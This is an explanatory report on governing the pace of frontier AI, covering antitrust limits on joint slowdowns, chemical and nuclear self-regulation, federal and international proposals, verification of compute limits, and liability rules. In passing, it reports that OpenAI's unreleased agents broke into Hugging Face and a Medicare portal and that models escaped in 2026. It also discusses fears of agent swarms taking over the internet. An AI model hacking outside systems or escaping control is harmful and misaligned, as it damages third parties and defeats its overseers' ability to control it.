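In the same essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies then approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

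Current and former antitrust officials were skeptical of the request for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were trying to keep newcomers out. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because it is already legal. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

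Kanter and Felstead can both be right, because they mostly mean different kinds of cooperation. Agreeing not to train a model reduces what companies sell, while sharing a newly found way to defeat a model's safeguards does not. The most relevant official guidance covers only information sharing. In a 2014 statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical details of cyberattacks without antitrust trouble. Mondaq notes that this statement does not necessarily settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

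There is also no current general guidance on collaboration between competitors. The two agencies' guidelines dated from 2000 and included a safety zone for groups with no more than 20% of the market. The Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies consulted on new guidelines from February to May 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, but had issued none by July, when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. In October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and in mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether safety cooperation needed it (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). A new 20% safety zone would not help the leading developers much, since together they almost certainly hold a larger share of the market.

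Developers can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable answer would help but would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American courts generally let competitors lobby together for such a law, even if it would restrict all of them.

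Fear of collusion is reasonable. For about five years, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed at regular technical meetings not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the arrangement. Engineers at those meetings could have described them as work on common standards. The AI companies have also promised to hold regular meetings about standards, and Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that these may raise antitrust concerns.

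Competitors could cause harm without slowing down. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. If Congress later turned the accord's four layers into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for audits and committees. Safer models may justify that expense, but the companies that set the standard should not be the only ones to decide.

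Some safeguards would reduce the risk of collusion. Developers could report test results to an auditor. The auditor would tell the other developers only whether to stop, and would keep prices, customers and launch dates out of the exchange. The agreement could expire after a year unless a public authority renewed it. Outsiders could check whether a pause produced the safety work meant to justify it.

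### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after accidents. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers began a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American industry association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept principles and detailed codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. In its early years, the American programme did not require outside inspection and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

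Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Using government records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, they compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members were reducing their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it cut its emissions, so membership gave it little reason to cut them.

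Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ in ways that emissions records do not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods meant to correct for this. In 2013 they reported that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but cut its accident rate by about 69%. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own factory and injures its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI companies respond in the same way, a pledge without penalties may do more to prevent theft of their model weights than attacks by their agents on outsiders. The American chemical association later required outside auditors to certify its members.

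The American nuclear industry designed a stronger system after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the companies that ran reactors created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant for weeks. The team watches operators at work, interviews them and rates the plant. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with one another's. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

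INPO also relied on a regulator that could close a plant. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. While the plant was closed and losing money, INPO wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells the story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere would threaten every company.

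Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. The reactors' output rose from 56% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by 2002. INPO can't take all the credit, because the regulator tightened its rules in the same years and there was no comparable group of American reactors outside INPO.

| | Responsible Care in its early years | INPO | White House Accord |
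|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a member | Mostly the member itself | Teams that include staff from other companies | An auditor the company chooses |
| Who sees the result | Mostly the member | Other chief executives and the insurer | The company's own board |
| What can happen to a bad performer | No explicit penalty | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, closure by the regulator | No stated penalty |

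The Frontier Model Forum could take on some of INPO's work, for instance by sending engineers from several companies to inspect another company's training systems. That would be harder than it was for the nuclear industry. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer from one could study another's control room without learning how to take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use.

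## Laws and international bodies

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everybody down together. The signatories warn about automated AI research and write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that the means to do this do not exist yet and their companies cannot develop them alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down now.

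The "Pacing the Frontier" petition had 1,134 signatories that evening, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total the next day. By 4 August the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026), in which the congressman endorsed the petition. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, which estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories.

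The statement asks only for preparation, so people with very different views could sign it. Seventy signatories added public comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wants binding regulation immediately. Dylan Moore of OpenAI insists that the United States keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wants to take up China's stated interest in cooperating on safety.

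Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, thinks the wording is much too soft. He points out that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi agrees about the danger but defends the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, raises the more practical problem that nobody has settled what pacing means or how to enforce it. He expects policymakers to rush into a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first.

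### What a state can add

A government can punish a company for breaking a rule, send inspectors without an invitation, and bind companies that refuse to sign voluntary agreements. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic because Anthropic let it in. Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice but still has to obey the AI Act. The power to bind unwilling companies matters most when a single careless company could do great damage, because an agreement among the others would not prevent it.

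The United States has no federal law of this kind for frontier AI. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), legislation has largely stalled because Republicans in Congress have followed President Trump in resisting regulation. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump could veto what they pass.

### Amodei's proposals

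Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for more each time in essays he published in June, September and November 2026. The June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside testers would check models above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

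By September, Amodei was persuaded that testing was not enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how dangerous ones would behave. He thought an extra year or two would now be very useful, since current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, joint limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

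In November Amodei set out five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. A large developer planning a much more capable model would have to assess the risks before training begins and again before staff start to use the model. A government agency or a licensed private organisation would test the model, and regulators could stop its training, internal use or release. Evaluators with nearly the same access as an employee would check that the safeguards worked as described.

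If training ended on 1 March, the developer could not use the model to make later ones more capable until at least 30 April, and perhaps 30 May. It could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Finally, the agency would set capability thresholds, and the developer could not train or release a model that exceeded one until its safety and security had improved to match. Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds.

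The June proposal focused on release, whereas the November one also covers training and use inside the company. This change matters because OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Both proposals depend on somebody judging correctly whether a model is safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that the tests and audits would have any force and worries that a determined company could write a risk assessment that met the rules but revealed little.

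### How much time a wait would buy

A waiting period slows research by making people work with an older model. If a developer finishes a better model every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves its researchers one model behind 75% of the time, compared with about 12% for the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. If AI speeds up development until a new model arrives every 60 days, a 90-day wait always keeps them at least one model behind.

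In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since its research continues, though Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low. These are medians from very wide ranges, and nobody has been able to test the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

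Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the wait but considers it far too short. The group thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China raced ahead anyway, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI offers great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still reject a pause that every country joined. If he would, his real disagreement with Lifland is about how hard the safety problem is.

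### OpenAI's blueprint and the bill to ban superintelligence

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is a blueprint for federal law. Under its central rule, developers would have to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, for testing before release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the Trump administration's executive order of the same week, which makes testing voluntary and assigns it to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service.

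Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, CAISI could not stop a release, whatever it found. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although the duties to test models and protect whistleblowers both depend on the term.

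OpenAI wants Congress to copy the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. Khan's most serious objection is that Congress can override a state law in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring self-improvement and loss of control. Until then, California's act would have no force on these risks and the federal system would not yet work. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI was ready. Amodei would make federal law a minimum and let states go further in most areas. OpenAI has since said that it expects to support bills that materially raise safety standards.

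Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until there were comprehensive federal regulations. Sanders compares slowing AI development to easing off the accelerator when the car is heading for a cliff. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and add criminal penalties.

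The main advantage of a ban over Amodei's plan is that nobody has to judge whether a particular model's safeguards are good enough. But a ban needs a legal test for "surpasses". AI already beats almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics and fails at some tasks that most people find easy. A ban on any superhuman ability would prohibit products already on sale, and a ban only on AI that is better than people at everything might take effect too late. The temporary pause would avoid this problem while it lasted.

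| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | No release, once testing has finished or the deadline has passed | The developer |
| Amodei's testing plan, June | Release of models that pose an unacceptable risk in four areas | The government, using outside tests |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Also unsafe training and internal use, and early use of a much more capable model to improve its successors | An agency such as CAISI |
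| Sanders and Casar's bill, September | Superintelligent AI for good, and advanced development until federal rules exist | Congress |

### Four kinds of international institution

American law could not stop a developer in China from building an AI system that it prohibited in California. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, set out four possible international institutions. By December 2026, governments had created something close to only one of the four.

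| Institution | What it would do | Older example | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Establish what experts agree on about AI's risks and benefits | The UN's climate panel | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Standards and inspection body | Set safety standards and check that countries apply them | The International Civil Aviation Organization | None with inspectors |
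| Access body | Spread the benefits of advanced AI to countries that lack it | Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines | A proposed UN fund |
| Joint safety project | Pool researchers, computing and models for safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Cooperation between national testing institutes |

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The panel's 40 experts summarise research but do not tell governments what to do, and their remit excludes military uses. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. Ho and colleagues had warned that a commission of this kind might find little settled science to report and could become politicised. The American vote suggests that the worry about politicisation was justified.

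The standards body would matter most for a slowdown. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments, not airlines, and cannot punish anyone, but countries enforce its standards against one another. In 2021 the FAA found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of them, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until 2023. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested that countries similarly refuse AI products from places that failed an international inspection, and they might also refuse to sell those places chips. This would give even a country that never signed a reason to comply.

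Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to go further with a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact, which is still only a plan, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

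The United States and China have held talks about AI, but neither is bound by them. In September the White House announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains such a promise.

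The binding rules come from individual states and the European Union, whose AI Act covers foreign companies that sell there, including Google and Meta. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it, but it exempts national security and lets governments choose how to apply it to private companies. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become or how fast a country may develop one.

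### Checking a slowdown in another country

If the United States and China agreed that, for a year, neither would train a model with more than 10^26 operations, each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and what they were computing.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second might average 40% of that in practice, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 such chips 90 days. The chips and their cooling would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as more than 35,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a building with that much cooling equipment, and the electricity supplier will know about it.

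Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a three-part system for checking what AI chips are used for. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model in its memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove that the copy came from a permitted training run. Governments would track chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips. If 1% of the declared chips had been used in a forbidden run, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

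The sample would miss undeclared chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The middle estimate is more than four times what the forbidden run would need, so inspectors could not rely on a register that began today.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check one another's large AI projects using several overlapping methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these depend on technology that nobody has built yet. It is difficult to show an inspector that a chip is following the rules without revealing the model, which is a trade secret and possibly a military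 secret.

Some promises would be hard to check even with that technology. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for a grader, which looks a lot like answering customers. Better methods let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit on operations weakens every year. Nobody can prove that a model no longer exists, since one with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable disk. Amodei's waiting period may be the hardest to check across a border, because an inspector would have to show that researchers had not used a particular model for a particular purpose. That would probably mean reading a foreign company's internal records.

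Rival states have accepted close inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and monitored what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Neither group needed access to the design offices. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. Inspectors could check a limit on very large data centres much as they checked the missile factories, but a promise to slow research would be closer to the biological weapons ban.

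### Companies that write their own rules

Many of the most detailed proposals come from the companies the laws would govern. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator and uses the rules to protect itself. Khan sees several openings for capture in OpenAI's blueprint, under which CAISI would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. The blueprint also defines safety narrowly as preventing catastrophes, leaving out privacy violations, fraud and discrimination, the harms regulators most often pursue.

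Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but says, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that Anthropic had so far supported "exactly one federal bill". That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic did support state disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, but those laws don't give anyone the power to stop a model. Amodei has promised to make a law based on his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

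Aviation, which Amodei takes as his model, has had a serious case of this problem. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. But the FAA also grounded the aircraft for 20 months and made Boeing change it. A regulator that can be too close to an industry may still be better than none, if it has the power to block a product.

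OpenAI and Amodei would both apply their rules only to the most advanced developers, which answers much of the usual complaint about regulatory capture, that large companies support rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Khan points out that a start-up would still face the full cost just as it caught up, so Congress should decide where to set the threshold and who pays for testing. Khan thinks the government could do the testing itself, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. This might be faster and more independent than licensing a new industry of private assessors.

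Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that independence would not be enough. They argue that nobody knows how to tell reliably whether a model will be dangerous, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. They would prefer rules that do not depend on judging each model. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power used for AI research, which inspectors could measure more easily, though a cap would also restrict harmless work.

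### A regulator with too much power

An agency that can stop an AI company's research could abuse that power, for example by favouring a president's allies or delaying a rival's model while a preferred company caught up. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, who signed the July statement, warned that many plans for a pause would leave AI in a few hands. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite being "deeply wary" of what governments might do with the technology. If Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, is right that Trump controls what that agency does, he might control an AI regulator too.

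Amodei would limit the agency to defined dangers and a set procedure, with protection against political favouritism. Congress could also require public consultation, written reasons and a right of appeal, as it does for many other agencies. But these protections take time, and a company could keep appealing an order to stop a dangerous training run until the run had finished. One solution is to let the agency halt a run immediately but require it to justify the order to a court within days. Lifland expects some decisions to be contested whatever the procedure, because the science of measuring risk is weak. He still prefers a government's judgement to that of a company with billions of dollars at stake.

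Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised a different concern, that rules covering only public models would push the most powerful ones into private use by a select few. The November version of Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern by covering internal use. To address it fully, the plan would also have to apply the same rules to the government's own models.

### Losing ground to China

Alex Zhao of OpenAI thinks that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that a race with China is the greater danger. If the United States slows down alone, China may catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would therefore combine a slowdown with limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and with stronger protection against model theft. He would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of data centres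 abroad.

This objection matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. Amodei thinks the American lead is rarely more than a year. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would last up to five months, which would use up much of that lead but probably not all of it. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, and because that is several times longer than the lead, he wants a deal with China first. The two parts of Amodei's plan also conflict, because a government that is trying to cut off China's supply of chips will find it harder to persuade China to open its data centres to inspectors.

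### Countries without a seat

Most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments had no part in the Paris Call or the talks in Shenzhen. Their citizens would also suffer in any catastrophe, and a limit on computing might keep them from building AI of their own. thezvi's post on the July statement includes the argument that a slowdown could start with the United States and China alone, since most other countries would probably follow. This is realistic about which countries hold power, and waiting for 193 countries to agree might take too long to avert the danger. But the other countries would have little reason to track chips or report a secret data centre on their territory under a rule that the two wrote for themselves.

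Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them and to accept inspections. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers broke that promise, but almost every country has stayed in the treaty. An access body of the kind Ho and colleagues describe could offer a similar exchange for AI, although it would have to avoid spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion to help developing countries build basic AI capacity, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one month that autumn.

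## Who pays when several parties caused the harm

When an AI system does damage, the victim bears the loss unless the law makes someone else pay. Courts already have rules for dividing losses among several wrongdoers, which they have long applied to road accidents and explosions. How much the victim recovers depends heavily on which rule applies.

### Fault, strict, several and joint liability

Under fault liability, a victim has to show that the defendant was careless or intended the harm. The customer in the pharmacy example would need to prove, say, that the developer's managers should not have released the model after reading its test results. Under strict liability, the customer would have to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, however careful the maker had been.

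If several parties are liable, the law also needs a rule for dividing the compensation among them. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim may claim the whole loss from any one party, which can then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose an AI agent damages a factory, causing a loss of 100 million. A court attributes 50% to the model's developer, 30% to the firm that built a product on the model, and 20% to the firm that used the product. The product builder is bankrupt.

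| Amounts in millions | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | 50 | 71.4 |
| Product builder pays | 0 | 0 |
| User firm pays | 20 | 28.6 |
| Factory owner recovers | 70 | 100 |

Under joint and several liability, the two solvent companies split the damages in proportion to their fault, 50 to 20, so the developer ends up paying 100 × 50/70, or about 71.4 million. The factory owner could collect the full 100 million from the user firm, which would then have to pursue the developer for the developer's share. If the developer also went bankrupt, the user firm would pay the full 100 million, five times its own share.

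The user firm could fairly complain, much as a group member could if blamed for what the group did. But under several liability the factory owner, who did nothing wrong, loses 30 million. The companies at least had a chance to check whether the builder was insured.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union imposes strict, joint and several liability for defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

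Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them. The business that pays can then pursue the others under national law. No business can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

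In the pharmacy case, the customer could sue the software firm, which made the assistant, and the developer, which made a defective component. The directive would normally not cover the pharmacy chain unless it had put its own brand on the assistant. The pharmacist's careless approval would not reduce what the two manufacturers owe, but the customer's own fault in leaving out the dose might reduce it.

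The customer would still have to prove the defect and its link to the injury. But a court can order the developer to hand over evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the developer can try to rebut this. A developer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers will probably use that defence often.

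They may also argue that a wrong answer is information, which the directive does not cover. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, although its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes had injured a reader. The customer could reply that the assistant is software designed to answer medical questions, and that it malfunctioned.

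The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. Hugging Face would get nothing because it is a company, and neither would the factory owner if the factory was used only for business. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes them.

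Each member state must write the directive into its own law, and some are late. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft. Britain is considering a similar change. Its Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is consulting until January 2027 on whether software and AI should count as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

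The European Commission also proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such a law back, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari thinks the AI Act is enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak would extend liability to testing and development. This would cover a gap in the product rules, which don't apply to the models that escaped in 2026 because OpenAI had not put them on the market.

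### The United States

American victims mostly rely on state law, and states have different rules on joint liability. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. The factory owner would recover 70 million there, but would recover everything if the developer's share were 51%. In an ordinary negligence case in California, each defendant can owe the whole financial loss but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

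Courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a case in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against the maker of a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a teenager's death. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling.

Some scholars would make the people behind an AI agent liable for its wrongs, just as employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. But *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, or civil wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so the victim has to show that a person or company was at fault or that the product was defective.

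Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue. The Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create separate liability for developers and deployers and limit unfair waivers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that courts could sometimes infer, with less direct proof, that a design defect caused the harm. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), a draft by Representative Lori Trahan would help third parties sue developers.

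MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would hold liable anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would also be criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know what an agent could do and did not build in reasonable safeguards. OpenAI was both developer and operator when its models broke into Hugging Face, so it could not have passed the blame to another company.

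Other proposals would limit liability. The Fulcrum describes federal proposals under which developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools. If criminals used a chatbot to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue only the criminals, who are hard to find and seldom able to pay. Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed protecting developers from civil claims when trained professionals use their systems, unless the developer was reckless or committed wilful misconduct, according to NBC News.

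### Should following the rules protect a company?

In a passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes and endorses, Dario Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He thinks companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that the law should apportion responsibility by fault. This is milder than the European rule, because a careful company would owe nothing even if its model was defective. He does not explain what should happen to a bankrupt company's share. If apportioning by fault means several liability, the factory owner still loses 30 million.

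The best argument for a liability shield is that it could make companies more open. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a trade in which companies receive immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Companies have a reason to want this because what they publish can be used against them in court, and California's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's own publications. A shield would also protect a company that did what regulators asked from being judged in hindsight by a jury.

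But a developer with a full shield from liability could ignore a danger that the rules had missed, even if its own testers had found it. AI rules will miss many dangers, because the technology changes faster than legislatures do and because AI companies help write the rules.

American medical law has tried both approaches. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval protected a catheter's maker from a lawsuit after the catheter burst inside a patient. A year later it let a musician who had lost an arm sue the maker of an approved drug over its warnings. Congress had written protection from such lawsuits into the law on devices but not into the law on prescription drugs. This protection is easier to defend when a regulator has studied the product in depth before its sale, as happened with the catheter, but no American regulator has to approve a frontier model.

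Under the European directive, obeying the law protects a company from liability only if doing so caused the defect, for example if the law required a medical system to shut down whenever its monitoring failed, and the shutdown injured a patient. If a company breaks a mandatory safety rule, however, the court presumes a defect.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports suing AI companies but objects to people who argue that liability makes new rules unnecessary. Amodei agrees that a safe industry needs both liability and regulation.

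### Harm that lawsuits miss

Liability does little to deter harm that nobody can trace to its cause. Suppose AI raises the number of computer break-ins from 100 a month to 150. A third of the victims were attacked because of AI, but no victim can tell whether they are one of them. Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the loss, so all 150 would lose their cases. If AI raised the number to 210, the probability that it caused any given break-in would pass one half, and all 210 victims could win, including the 100 whom hackers would have attacked anyway.

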